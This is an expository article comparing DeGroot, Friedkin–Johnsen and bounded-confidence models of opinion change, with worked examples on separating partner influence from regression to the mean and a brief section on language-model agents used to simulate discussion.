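# Regression to the Mean and Partner Influence in Individual Opinion Change: DeGroot and Bounded-Confidence Models Compared

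## How opinion change is measured, and two patterns found in it

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change through contact with other people, and of the agreement or division that results. Two patterns recur in its data: people who start a discussion with an extreme view tend to report a milder one afterwards, and people tend to finish with a view closer to that of the person they talked to. Averaging models explain both patterns by assuming that each person mixes other people's opinions into their own. Bounded-confidence models add the limit that people mix in only opinions already near theirs. But both patterns can also appear in questionnaire data when nobody has influenced anybody, because people seldom answer the same question exactly the same way twice.

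### From an opinion to a number

Researchers measure opinion change as a difference between numbers, which usually come from surveys. The Likert scale, introduced in 1932, offers five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neutral" in the middle. The European Social Survey often asks for a number from 0 to 10 and labels only the two ends. Other scales leave out the neutral answer, which forces people to lean one way or the other. The choice of scale matters for any claim that people move toward "the middle". In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) point out that on a scale from 1 to 10 many respondents may treat 5 as the midpoint, although the arithmetic midpoint is 5.5.

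*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a scale with no neutral answer. Its dataset has complete records for 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group received one of 107 contested statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", and each member chatted with the other three in turn. Before the first chat and after the last, everyone privately chose one of six labels: certainly disagree, probably disagree, lean disagree, lean agree, probably agree, or certainly agree. Numbered from 1 to 6, the labels have a midpoint of 3.5, which nobody can choose.

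Some opinions are numerical to begin with. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) count as opinions both a person's belief about the average speed of cars on a highway and their view of how good or bad it is to drive at that speed. Only the first has a correct value, so someone may adopt a partner's figure for it simply because the partner seems better informed. That reason doesn't apply to whether euthanasia can be justified, because a partner can't have looked up the answer.

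Researchers can also score opinions from text. Participants in *DEBATE* wrote a short public post before each chat, and a language model scored the position each post expressed. This scoring adds its own error, though Chuang and colleagues found broadly the same results when people or a different language model labelled the posts. Posts may also differ from private answers. Starnini and colleagues note that people may exaggerate in public, for instance as a negotiating tactic, or tone down a view under pressure to conform. A shift in someone's posts is therefore weak evidence that their private opinion has shifted.

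Each of these procedures produces a number, here called a person's *stance*, that records their opinion of one statement on a fixed scale. Subtracting one stance from another treats all steps on the scale as equal, which is a convenient simplification. On the six-point scale, moving from 3 to 4 takes a person from disagreeing to agreeing, while moving from 5 to 6 only makes someone who already agrees more sure.

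### One pair, two patterns

Suppose Ines and Tom talk about euthanasia. Ines is certain that it can be justified, and Tom leans toward disagreeing. Each reports their stance before and after the talk.

| | Initial stance | Final stance | Change score | Partner gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Tom | 3 | 4 | +1 | +3 |

The *change score* is a person's final stance minus their initial one. The *partner gap* is the partner's initial stance minus the person's own. If the two have the same sign, the person has moved toward the partner. *Convergence* is a fall in the spread of stances within a group. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the group's average. For this pair, it drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Real groups converge far less. In the groups that Chuang and colleagues set aside for testing, the standard deviation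 of people's private stances fell by about 0.10 on average.

Ines's single change of opinion fits both patterns. She moderated from "certainly" to "probably", and she closed a third of the gap to Tom, so a researcher could count the change as evidence for either pattern. This overlap is unavoidable because she started at 6, the top of the scale, where any move toward a partner who differs from her is also a move away from the extreme.

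Tom could have moved toward Ines without being influenced by her, though his change looks more informative because he started near the middle. A tendency to drift toward the midpoint of 3.5 would raise his opinion by half a point, and because he can report only whole numbers, he might well tick 4. Or he may have hovered between 3 and 4 on both occasions, unaffected by the talk. Milder views can even come from rejecting a partner. Starnini and colleagues describe models with "distancing", in which people move away from a message. In such a model, someone at 5 who moves away from a partner at 6 ends up nearer the middle.

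*Partner influence* is movement toward the partner's stance that would not have happened with a different partner. If Ines would still have come down to 5 after talking to someone who also stood at 6, Tom's stance was not the reason for her change. Researchers cannot tell this from one pair, because Ines can have only one first conversation about euthanasia. They have to compare many people who start from the same stance and meet partners with different stances.

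Chuang and colleagues plotted change scores against partner gaps without that comparison, using each participant's first partner, and found that people tended to move in the partner's direction. That may well be influence, but enough careless answers would also produce an upward slope without it. A participant's initial stance is subtracted in both quantities, so an error in it shifts both the same way. Someone who would normally answer 5 but carelessly answers 6 gets a gap that is too low and, on answering normally the second time, a change score that is also too low.

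Two experiments show that regression to the mean can be mistaken for social influence in practice. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, asked 13 students to rate 280 photographs of faces from 1 to 8, and to rate them all again half an hour later. After each first rating, the students were told that the average rating of 200 other students was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. The computer assigned each face a fictitious group rating, equal to the student's own or up to three points above or below it. The students could not have conformed to ratings they never saw, yet the standard analysis found that they had shifted toward the group (a regression coefficient of 0.082, p < 0.001). When the analysis controlled for the initial rating, the coefficient fell to 0.005 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.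 The apparent shift has the same explanation as in Ines's case. High first ratings tend to come down anyway, and they were mostly paired with lower group ratings because a rating near the top of the scale leaves little room for a higher one.

In Yu and Chen's other experiment, fifteen students twice gave numerical estimates of their own risk of 80 misfortunes, again without seeing the average risk that was supposedly on display. As before, the correction reduced the coefficient, here from 0.318 to a statistically insignificant 0.07. Yu and Chen argue that studies without this correction may overstate conformity, by an amount that is unclear from the studies themselves. They do not conclude that all the conformity in earlier studies was an artefact.

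### Three meanings of "regression to the mean"

The change in the face ratings is usually called regression to the mean. In discussions of opinion change, the phrase can mean three different things, and arguments go wrong when a writer switches between them.

Regression to the mean is, strictly, a statistical tendency. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes it as universal wherever two paired measurements are less than perfectly correlated. If one is extreme, the other will on average be less so. A student with an outstanding midterm score will probably do a little worse in the final exam, even if they are just as able as before. Francis Galton worked this out in the 1880s from the heights of families. Very tall parents had children who were on average shorter than they were, and very tall children also had parents who were on average shorter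 than they were. A cause that acts on the children cannot explain the second finding. Opinion data allow the same check. If people who *finish* at 6 had, on average, milder stances at the start, then some of the apparent moderation of those who *start* at 6 is probably regression too.

"The mean" here is the average of whatever population one chooses to compare the person with. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, gives the example of a male student who should expect to gain or lose weight depending on whether he is compared with all students or only with men. The reply also objects that "regression" names no cause and so cannot explain a change. This is correct, and it is why the term should be kept out of any list of psychological mechanisms, but the tendency still complicates attempts to measure partner influence.

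People also use "regression to the mean" for the psychological claim that discussion actually makes people more moderate, whoever they talk to. A better name for this is a *pull toward the scale's midpoint*, which is 3.5 on the six-point scale. Such a pull might exist if, for example, having to explain a view exposes its weak spots. One reason to doubt it is that Starnini and colleagues report a "polarity effect" in the psychological literature, in which people are less likely to change their opinion the more extreme it is.

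Finally, the phrase can refer to a *pull toward the group's mean*, a real tendency to move toward the average stance in the discussion. This mean can lie anywhere on the scale. In a group with stances of 6, 6, 5 and 3, the mean is 5, so moving toward it can take the member at 3 past the scale's midpoint. With only two people, the mean lies halfway between them, so a pair like Ines and Tom can't show whether a person responds to the partner or to the average.

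These tendencies can pull one person in opposite directions. Suppose a person answers 4 on a statement where the average over everyone surveyed is 5, and their discussion group's mean is 2. Measurement error alone makes a second answer above 4 more likely than one below it. A pull toward the scale's midpoint would lower the stance slightly, and a pull toward the group's mean could lower it a good deal. Each of these outcomes could be described as "regressed to the mean".

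Psychologists use the term *group polarization* when discussion moves a group's average opinion further in the direction it already favoured. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) measures it as the average of members' individual ratings after discussion minus their initial average. A group can polarize in this sense and converge at the same time, if its members gather around a position more extreme than their initial average, so a fall in spread is not evidence that opinions have become more moderate.

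### From one person to a whole society

A model of opinion dynamics consists of a rule for how one person's stance changes after an encounter and an assumption about who meets whom. The modeller applies the rule repeatedly to see where the stances end up. In the earliest models, two people who interact each move toward the other by a constant fraction of the distance between them. Flache and colleagues recount that mathematicians proved, for a broad class of such models, that everyone eventually agrees unless the network of contacts falls into separate pieces. Real societies plainly do not all end that way, and other rules predict other outcomes. *Linking theory and empirics* (2021) associates bounded confidence with lasting fragmentation, and a rule by which people move away from those they disagree with can drive opinions to the two ends of the scale. Flache and colleagues warn that even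 subtle changes in the rule can profoundly alter the predicted outcome. Errors about a single conversation therefore grow as the rule is reapplied. If a researcher mistakes unreliable answers for partner influence, the model will predict agreement too soon, or where there will be none. If people really drift toward the scale's midpoint whoever they meet, they will tend to end up there wherever they began, whereas under pure averaging the point of agreement depends on their starting stances.

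### Why language-model agents raise the same question

A *language-model agent* is a language model instructed to hold a stance or play a person, and that exchanges messages with others. Researchers and companies use such agents as stand-ins for people. One such use, "silicon sampling", is asking a model how people would respond to a survey. Pew Research Center, which does not use the method for its own reporting, notes that studies have found that these estimates stereotype groups and understate public disagreement. In simulated discussion, the agents must also change their stances as people would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built from the survey records of a real deliberative panel. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

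The errors do not all run in one direction. When Chuang and colleagues gave agents the backgrounds and initial stances of their participants and let them talk, the spread of private stances in groups that ran on the model Llama-3.1-8B fell by 0.34, more than three times the fall among people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), by contrast, agents rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. When agents do converge, the cause is unclear, as it was with Ines and Tom. They may be responding to one another, or each may be moving toward its *default stance*, the position that the underlying model drifts toward on a topic whatever stance its instructions assign. Agents that share a model presumably share much of that default, so they could converge even if their messages had no effect on one another.

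Agents also exchange views in systems that don't simulate particular people. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The Stack describes a team of five agents, including a "Dr Challenger" that plays devil's advocate. Suppose the challenger's objections in such a system fade after a few exchanges. If the other agents' messages cause this, the designer can change which agents read which messages, and when. If the underlying model is drifting back to its default, rearranging the conversation will do little, and the designer needs a different model or different instructions.

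## Averaging models: DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen

Ines moved from 6 to 5 after talking to Tom, who had started at 3. In an averaging model, she gave her own stance a weight of two thirds and Tom's one third, so her new stance is (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 3) = 5. If everyone averages this way and meets partners at random, people with extreme stances will tend to move toward the group's mean, even though none of them responds to the mean itself.

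### From social forces to weighted averages

The social psychologist John French proposed an early version of the idea in 1956, in a theory of social power in groups. The mathematician Frank Harary restated and extended it in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). In French's theory, someone with power over a person pulls that person's opinion toward their own, and the pull is stronger the further apart the two opinions are. The person's attachment to their present opinion resists the change, and the resistance grows with the size of the change. The opinion settles where the forces balance, which is halfway between the two opinions if both forces grow at the same rate. If two people pull at that rate, it settles at the average of all three opinions.

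French gave every influence the same strength, but Harary let people differ in how firmly they hold their own view. In this version, a person with opinion *a* who hears opinion *b* moves to *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, where *r* is that person's firmness, between 0 and 1.

The statistician Morris DeGroot reached the general form in "Reaching a Consensus" (1974) by starting from a different problem. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that DeGroot was asking what a panel of experts should do when its members assign different probabilities to the same outcomes. In DeGroot's solution, each expert repeatedly replaces their own figures with a weighted average of the figures of the experts they trust. Nobody has to know what the whole panel thinks. The weights can take any non-negative values, as long as each person's weights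 add up to 1.

DeGroot's procedure was therefore a method for reaching agreement, which leaves open whether people behave that way. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, notes that repeated averaging is usually hard to justify as rational learning. One problem is double counting, because Tom's second opinion already contains part of Ines's first. Wolitzky suggests that the model may suit tastes and opinions better than beliefs about facts, which would make it reasonable to try for stances on euthanasia.

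In symbols, if person *i* gives weight wᵢⱼ to person *j*, their next stance is

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

If x lists everyone's stances and W is a table of everyone's weights, with one row per person, the update rule is x(t+1) = Wx(t). The weights stay the same in every round.

### Three people, round by round

Suppose a third person, Noor, starts at 2. Ines talks to both Tom and Noor, who never talk to each other. Under French's rule of equal weights, Tom and Noor each average their own stance with Ines's, and Ines averages all three stances. Proskurnikov and Tempo use this chain as an example. In the order Tom, Ines, Noor, the rows of W are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

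| Round | Tom | Ines | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 3.99 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| In the long run | 4 | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 4, although the mean of their initial stances is 3.67. Twice Tom's stance plus three times Ines's plus twice Noor's is 28 at the start and stays 28 after every round. After a round, twice Tom's new stance is the sum of Tom's and Ines's old stances, three times Ines's new stance is the sum of all three old stances, and twice Noor's new stance is the sum of Ines's and Noor's old stances. These add up to the same total as before. Once all three hold the same stance, seven times that stance must be 28, so it is 4.

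The final stance is a weighted average of the initial ones, with weights of 2/7 for Tom, 3/7 for Ines and 2/7 for Noor. Proskurnikov and Tempo call these weights *social power*. In any group that reaches agreement, each person who listens to you, including yourself, contributes their own social power times the weight they give you, and your social power is the sum of these contributions. Ines gets 1/2 × 2/7 from Tom, 1/3 × 3/7 from herself and 1/2 × 2/7 from Noor, which adds up to 3/7. Social power is therefore a measure of centrality, or how important someone's position in a network is, because people have more of it when powerful people listen to them.

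Giving more weight to one's own opinion also increases one's power. In a three-person example from Wolitzky, someone who keeps three quarters of the weight for their own opinion has 4/11 of the power, while someone who weights all three opinions equally has 3/11. The group settles on the simple mean of its initial opinions only if everyone has the same power. Harary showed that, in a group where everyone can influence everyone else directly or through others, power is equal exactly when the weights each person *receives* also add up to 1. For a pair, that means each gives the other the same weight.

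### When a group agrees, and how quickly

A DeGroot group can agree whatever its initial stances only if at least one person's stance can reach everyone else, directly or through others. This is one of two necessary conditions that Proskurnikov and Tempo state exactly. Two camps that each ignore all outsiders will generally stay apart, as will two individuals who never change their minds. A person who listens equally to both of those individuals ends up halfway between them. If only one camp ignores outsiders and everyone else hears from it, the whole group eventually adopts that camp's view, and the others' initial stances, however extreme, don't affect the outcome.

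The other condition rules out endless cycling. Wolitzky describes a group in which one person adopts the average of the other two, while those two copy the first. If the first starts at 1 and the others at 0, they swap opinions every round and never settle. Formally, within the set of people who listen to nobody outside it, the lengths of all the loops of influence must have no common factor greater than 1. This holds if at least one person in that set gives some weight to their own opinion. People rarely discard their own opinion completely, so the condition about who can reach whom is the one that matters for real groups.

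Whether a group reaches agreement depends only on who listens to whom, but the sizes of the weights affect how long it takes. The speed depends on the *eigenvalues* of W. One eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which further averaging leaves unchanged. The others are the factors by which particular patterns of disagreement shrink in each round.

For Tom, Ines and Noor, the other two eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/6, and the table shows the effect of both. Tom and Noor each move halfway toward Ines, so the difference between them halves every round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The difference between Ines and the average of the other two shrinks to a sixth of its size and changes sign each round, from 3.5 to −0.58 to 0.10. After a few rounds, nearly all the remaining disagreement is between Tom and Noor, because their difference shrinks more slowly.

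The same holds in larger groups. The second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, λ₂, sets the long-run speed. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, express this speed as the number of rounds disagreement takes to halve, ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|). Disagreement halves in one round when λ₂ is 0.5, and in between six and seven when it is 0.9. Their language-model agents roughly matched the predicted speed but not the predicted final stance.

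### One conversation with one partner

Many studies measure a person before and after a single conversation. In that case the model has one unknown, the influence weight w, which is the share of the partner gap that the person closes:

final stance = (1 − w) × own initial stance + w × partner's initial stance

Subtracting the person's initial stance from both sides gives

change score = w × (partner's initial stance − own initial stance).

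For Ines, w was one third. The model assumes that w is the same whether the partner's opinion is one point away or five, an assumption that bounded-confidence models drop.

Now suppose a researcher assigns partners at random. Someone who starts at 6 is equally likely to meet a partner at 6, 5, 4 or 3, and has a w of one third. The four possible change scores are 0, −1/3, −2/3 and −1, with an average of −1/2. The average partner stands at 4.5, and one third of the distance from 6 to 4.5 is also −1/2. This works for any set of partners, because the average of w × (partner − self) is w × (average partner − self). So with random partners,

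expected change = w × (group mean − own initial stance).

Strictly speaking, the mean is taken over a person's possible partners, so it excludes the person. In a group of four, a member is a third farther from the mean of the other three than from the mean of all four. In a large pool of participants, the difference is negligible.

People with extreme stances will therefore move toward the group's mean on average, and those furthest from it will move most. This can happen without anyone knowing the mean, wanting to fit in, or becoming more moderate through discussion. French had derived a similar result for people who hear the whole group at once. In that theorem, which Harary quotes, a deviant member's opinion changes in proportion to the sum of its distances from everyone else's.

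Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, call it "seriously misleading" to treat an effect of the average peer opinion as evidence that people are conforming to a norm. The average predicts what people do because it sums up many separate influences. Friedkin and Cook (1990), in *Peer Group Influence*, similarly call the mean of peers' opinions an "analytical construction", whether or not the group has a norm.

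The prediction is about averages, so an individual need not move toward the group's mean. In the first round of the example, Tom went from 3 to 4.5, well past the initial mean of 3.67, because the only person he listened to was at 6. Random assignment makes such differences between partners cancel out. When people choose whom to talk to, the average partner of someone at 6 may well be at 5 or higher, so the expected movement is smaller.

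### What the correlations should look like

If everyone has the same w and answers without error, the change score is an exact multiple of the partner gap, so the two correlate at 1. The change score also correlates with the initial stance, at about −0.71. With random partners from the same population, the partner's stance and the person's own are unrelated and equally variable, so each contributes half of the variance in the gap. The gap's correlation with the person's own stance is therefore the square root of one half, or about 0.71, with a minus sign because a higher initial stance lowers the gap. Since the change score is a multiple of the gap, it has the same correlation with the initial stance, whatever the value of w.

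In these data, people with the same partner gap change by the same amount wherever they started, so the initial stance has no effect of its own. A researcher who looked only at the initial stances would still find that high scorers strongly tend to come down and low scorers to go up, and might conclude that discussion makes people moderate.

The correlation of −0.71 depends on how people are paired. If partners' stances correlate at r, it is −√((1 − r)/2). For example, if people tend to talk to like-minded others and r is 0.5, the correlation is −0.5. If a study instead matches each person with their mirror image on the scale, so that someone at 6 meets someone at 1 and someone at 5 meets someone at 2, the correlation is −1 and the partner gap is always twice the person's distance from the midpoint. This design maximises disagreement but cannot separate partner influence from a pull toward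 the scale's midpoint, so random pairing is better for this question.

### The group's mean or the scale's midpoint

The two pulls also differ in where movement should stop. Suppose a group's mean is 4.5 on the scale from 1 to 6, whose midpoint is 3.5, and one person starts at 4. If people average with random partners and w is 0.2, this person should rise by 0.1 on average. If people instead move a fifth of the way to the midpoint, whoever their partner is, this person should fall by 0.1.

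On a whole-number scale, only people at 4 in this group should move in different directions under the two accounts, up under averaging and down under the pull toward the midpoint. Under either account, those at 1, 2 and 3 should go up and those at 5 and 6 should come down, but by different amounts. Someone at 6, for example, should fall by 0.3 under averaging and by 0.5 under the pull toward the midpoint. If a researcher plots the average change against the initial stance, the line should cross zero at 4.5 under averaging and at 3.5 under the other account. The two lines coincide when the group's mean is 3.5, so researchers need statements on which opinion is lopsided to tell the accounts apart.

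Both processes could also operate together. If people close a share w of the partner gap and, in addition, a share k of the distance to some fixed centre, then

change score = w × partner's stance − (w + k) × own stance + k × centre.

Under pure averaging, k is zero, so a regression of the change score on the two initial stances should give coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. An own-stance coefficient of −0.5 and a partner coefficient of 0.3 would suggest an extra pull of strength 0.2. Dividing the constant term by that strength would then give the centre of the pull. A constant of 0.7 would put the centre at 3.5, the midpoint, and a constant of 0.9 would put it at 4.5. But unreliable answers also make the own-stance coefficient more negative, so a difference in size between the two coefficients does not by itself establish a pull.

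### Adding an anchor

In the DeGroot model, a person who keeps talking to others keeps moving, and after enough rounds their initial stance may hardly matter. Friedkin and Johnsen proposed a broader model that contains DeGroot's as a limiting case. In it, the circumstances that gave people their initial opinions, such as their personal characteristics, go on affecting them throughout the discussion. In each round, a person first averages the current stances as DeGroot's experts do, and then averages the result with their own initial stance:

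next stance = s × (weighted average of current stances) + (1 − s) × own initial stance

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the person's *susceptibility* to influence. At s = 1 the anchor disappears and the model becomes the DeGroot model. With anchors, the group usually settles into stable disagreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate this with four people, one of whom never changes their mind. The other three end up sharing that person's opinion when there are no anchors, but with anchors they move toward it and stay visibly apart.

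Suppose Ines starts at 6 and Tom at 3, each gives their own and the other's current stance equal weight, and s is two thirds for both. The average of their stances is 4.5. Two thirds of that plus one third of her initial 6 puts Ines at 5, and the same calculation with his initial 3 puts Tom at 4. They would reach the same stances in a DeGroot model, which has no anchors, if each closed a third of the gap between them.

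The match does not depend on these particular numbers. Before the first conversation, a person's current stance is their initial stance, so the anchor only reduces how far they move. The first change score is s × w × partner gap, so a before-and-after measurement yields only the product of s and w. A product of one third could mean a w of one third and no anchor, or a w of one half and an s of two thirds.

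A longer conversation does not help if the researcher still measures only at the beginning and the end. Friedkin and Johnsen showed that when a person with an anchor keeps responding to a partner who never moves, the person's total change is again a constant share of the initial gap. With the same weights as before, Ines would eventually close half the distance to Tom and stop at 4.5. A single round of DeGroot averaging with a w of one half would also take her to 4.5.

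The models separate once there is a third measurement. If Ines and Tom talk again, the DeGroot model takes them to 4.67 and 4.33, on their way to agreeing at 4.5. With anchors, they stay at 5 and 4 for good. In general, the second change under the Friedkin–Johnsen model is

s × w × (partner's current stance − own current stance) + (1 − s) × (own initial stance − own current stance).

The last term was zero in the first conversation, but a third measurement can reveal it. Because answers are whole numbers, Ines would probably report 5 in either case, so the test needs averages over many people rather than data from one pair.

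A conversation with a new partner who currently agrees with Ines would be a better test for an anchor than a second conversation with the same partner. If Ines, now at 5, talks to someone else at 5, averaging alone cannot move her, however her weights have changed, but an anchor should pull her back to 5.33. In a second conversation with the same partner, something other than an anchor could keep her at about 5. Wolitzky describes a variant of the DeGroot model in which people give others' opinions less weight over time, and she would stay there if that weight fell fast enough. A careless answer at the second measurement would produce a similar return, since someone who stood at 6 all along but ticked 5 by mistake would probably go back to 6. Detecting an anchor therefore takes at least three measurements, and the researcher also needs to know how reliable the answers are.

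Proskurnikov and Tempo also allow the anchor to come from somewhere other than the initial stance, for instance from the media. If the anchor differs from the initial stance, it can move a person in the first conversation, even when the partner agrees with them. If everyone's anchor were 3.5, the model would itself pull people toward the scale's midpoint, and two measurements could be enough to detect this pull.

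## Bounded-confidence models and the predictions that set them apart

In bounded-confidence models, people still average their stances with those of others, but only when the stances differ by no more than ε, the *confidence bound*. Ines and Tom started three points apart, so with a bound of two points neither would have moved, and Ines's step from 6 to 5 would need another explanation.

Papers on these models usually put stances on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on the six-point scale then becomes 0.2, and the gap between Ines and Tom becomes 0.6.

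### Meeting one person or hearing many

The two standard versions differ in how many people a person hears at once. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000), two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their stances differ by less than ε, each moves toward the other by a share w of the gap, where w is at most one half. Otherwise both keep their stances, on the reasoning that people so far apart "do not even bother to discuss", perhaps because they don't understand each other or have conflicting interests. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, 2001) adds another reading, in which ε measures how uncertain people are, and they disregard any view outside that range. An experimenter who makes people with distant views talk could still observe influence if such people merely avoid each other, but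 should observe none if they disregard distant views.

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, let everyone update at the same time. Each person adopts the plain average of their own stance and all others within ε of it. This is DeGroot averaging with new weights in every round, equal for everyone within ε and zero for the rest. Because the weights now depend on the stances, eigenvalues no longer determine the speed of convergence as they do in a DeGroot group, and Hegselmann and Krause relied largely on computer simulation.

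Suppose five people hold stances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

| Initial stance | Final stance, Hegselmann–Krause with ε = 0.25 | Final stance, Hegselmann–Krause with ε = 0.3 | Final stance, DeGroot with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a bound of 0.25, the person at 0.5 is influenced by nobody, because the nearest others are 0.3 away. The two people at the lower end influence only each other and meet at 0.1, the two at the upper end meet at 0.9, and nobody's stance changes after the first round. Deffuant's rule leads to the same final stances, since influence is again possible only within those two pairs. The person who started at 0.2 ends up nearer the extreme, whereas DeGroot averaging would have moved them to the centre.

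A bound of 0.3 is just wide enough to link the five people in a chain. The people at 0 and 0.5 still don't influence each other directly, but both influence the person at 0.2. After six rounds, all five hold an opinion of 0.5.

### How a group splits

Such a chain does not guarantee agreement. *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* (Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which six people start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with a bound of 0.2, so neighbours can influence each other. But the six end in two groups, at 0.334 and 0.666. The person who starts at 0.4 first moves toward the centre, to 0.42, then reverses direction and ends at 0.334.

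The turn happens because people crowd together at the ends. The most extreme people have neighbours on only one side, so they move inward and bunch up with the next person. In the fifth round, both members of the bunched pair are close enough to influence the person at 0.42, and together they outweigh the one person on the other side. Hegselmann and Krause observed the same sequence in larger groups, where stances condense near the extremes and the condensed regions then attract people from emptier areas. Once the gap between two neighbouring camps exceeds ε, it never closes.

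The number of opinion clusters that remain depends mainly on ε. In three runs with the same 625 random initial stances, Hegselmann and Krause found 38 surviving opinions at ε = 0.01, two at 0.15 and one at 0.25. For Deffuant's rule, Weisbuch and colleagues give the number of clusters as roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε), which is two when ε is 0.2. They saw a single cluster once ε exceeded 0.3, but Starnini and colleagues report that complete agreement in a very large population requires an ε above 0.5. The discrepancy probably arises because Deffuant and colleagues did not count the few per cent of people who remained near 0 or 1. These people matter most for a question about extreme views.

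When everyone has the same bound, a Hegselmann–Krause group provably stops changing after a finite number of rounds. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) cites the established result that any two final stances are either identical or more than ε apart. Nobody has a general formula for where the clusters form. One conjecture puts them about 2.2ε apart when the initial stances are evenly spread, but Bernardo and colleagues note that simulations suggest this may give only an upper limit on the number of clusters. A wider bound does not always bring people together. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example found by Hegselmann in which a slight increase in ε turns agreement into five clusters.

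So the final pattern of opinion in a population is a poor guide to what one person does in one conversation. Under Deffuant's rule, two people who start with nearly the same opinion, about midway between two emerging clusters, can end up in different clusters because they happened to meet different partners.

### What should happen to people with extreme views

Suppose the initial stances lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a person at x talks to one random partner. The DeGroot prediction is the same straight line as before, here with a group mean of 0.5:

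expected change = w(0.5 − x).

Under bounded confidence, only partners with opinions between x − ε and x + ε influence a person whose opinion is x. If x is at least ε from both ends of the scale, there are as many of these partners above x as below it, at the same distances. Their effects therefore cancel and the expected change is zero, although single conversations still move the person up or down.

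Near the lower end the balance fails, because the scale runs out. For someone closer to 0 than ε, the partners between 0 and x cancel those between x and 2x. That leaves the partners between 2x and x + ε. They make up a share ε − x of the population, and their average distance from the person is (ε + x)/2. Multiplying the two and applying the influence weight gives

expected change = w(ε² − x²)/2, for x below ε.

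At the upper end, the formula is mirrored and takes a minus sign. The formula holds for bounds up to 0.5. With wider bounds, people near the middle can hear everyone and behave exactly as in the DeGroot model.

With w = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, a person at 0 should move by 0.25 on average under DeGroot and by 0.01 under bounded confidence. The bounded-confidence shift is smaller because only one partner in five is within reach, that partner is 0.1 away on average, and the person closes half the distance. On the six-point scale, these shifts equal 1.25 points and 0.05 points. A narrow bound therefore cannot explain a large moderation of extreme views after one conversation with a random partner.

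Little or no moderation would be harder to interpret, because a DeGroot model with w = 0.02 also predicts a change of only 0.01 for the person at 0. The models differ for a person at 0.25, since DeGroot predicts a change of 0.005 and bounded confidence predicts none. Few studies could detect such a small difference.

The format of the discussion also changes the prediction. If the person at 0 hears the whole population at once, as in the Hegselmann–Krause model, they adopt the average opinion of everyone between 0 and 0.2 and move by 0.1. With the same bound, this is ten times the expected change from meeting one random partner.

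### Drifting toward the nearest crowd

Real stances are seldom evenly spread, and the two models' predictions differ more sharply when they are uneven. In a hypothetical population symmetric around 0.5, 10% of people are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 and 30% between 0.7 and 0.9. A person at 0.7 with a bound of 0.2 can be influenced by both groups. Each is 0.1 away on average, but the outer group is three times as large. With w = 0.5, the expected change is 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.01 outward. DeGroot averaging predicts a change of 0.1 toward the population's mean.

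For small bounds, the expected change is roughly (2/3)wε³ times the slope of the density, the curve showing how many people hold each stance. People drift uphill on this curve, toward the nearest concentration, wherever it lies. Weisbuch and colleagues showed mathematically that, across the whole population, peaks of opinion therefore grow and valleys empty until only narrow peaks are left.

Someone with a moderately strong view may become more extreme through averaging alone, because many like-minded people hold slightly more extreme views. A pull toward the scale's midpoint should instead make the same person milder.

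### What should happen as the partner gap grows

Partner influence distinguishes the models more directly, because under bounded confidence the share of the gap between a person's opinion and their partner's that the person closes drops from w to zero when the gap exceeds ε.

| Partner gap | Movement under DeGroot, w = 0.5 | Movement under bounded confidence, w = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
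| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |

Conversations between people who nearly agree cannot tell the models apart. Random pairing helps here. If stances are evenly spread, a quarter of random pairs are more than 0.5 apart, while people who choose their own partners may rarely talk across such a distance. (In a gap of exactly ε the original papers disagree, since Deffuant and colleagues require the difference to be smaller than the bound and Hegselmann and Krause allow it to be equal. On a whole-number scale the choice can decide whether people one step apart influence each other.)

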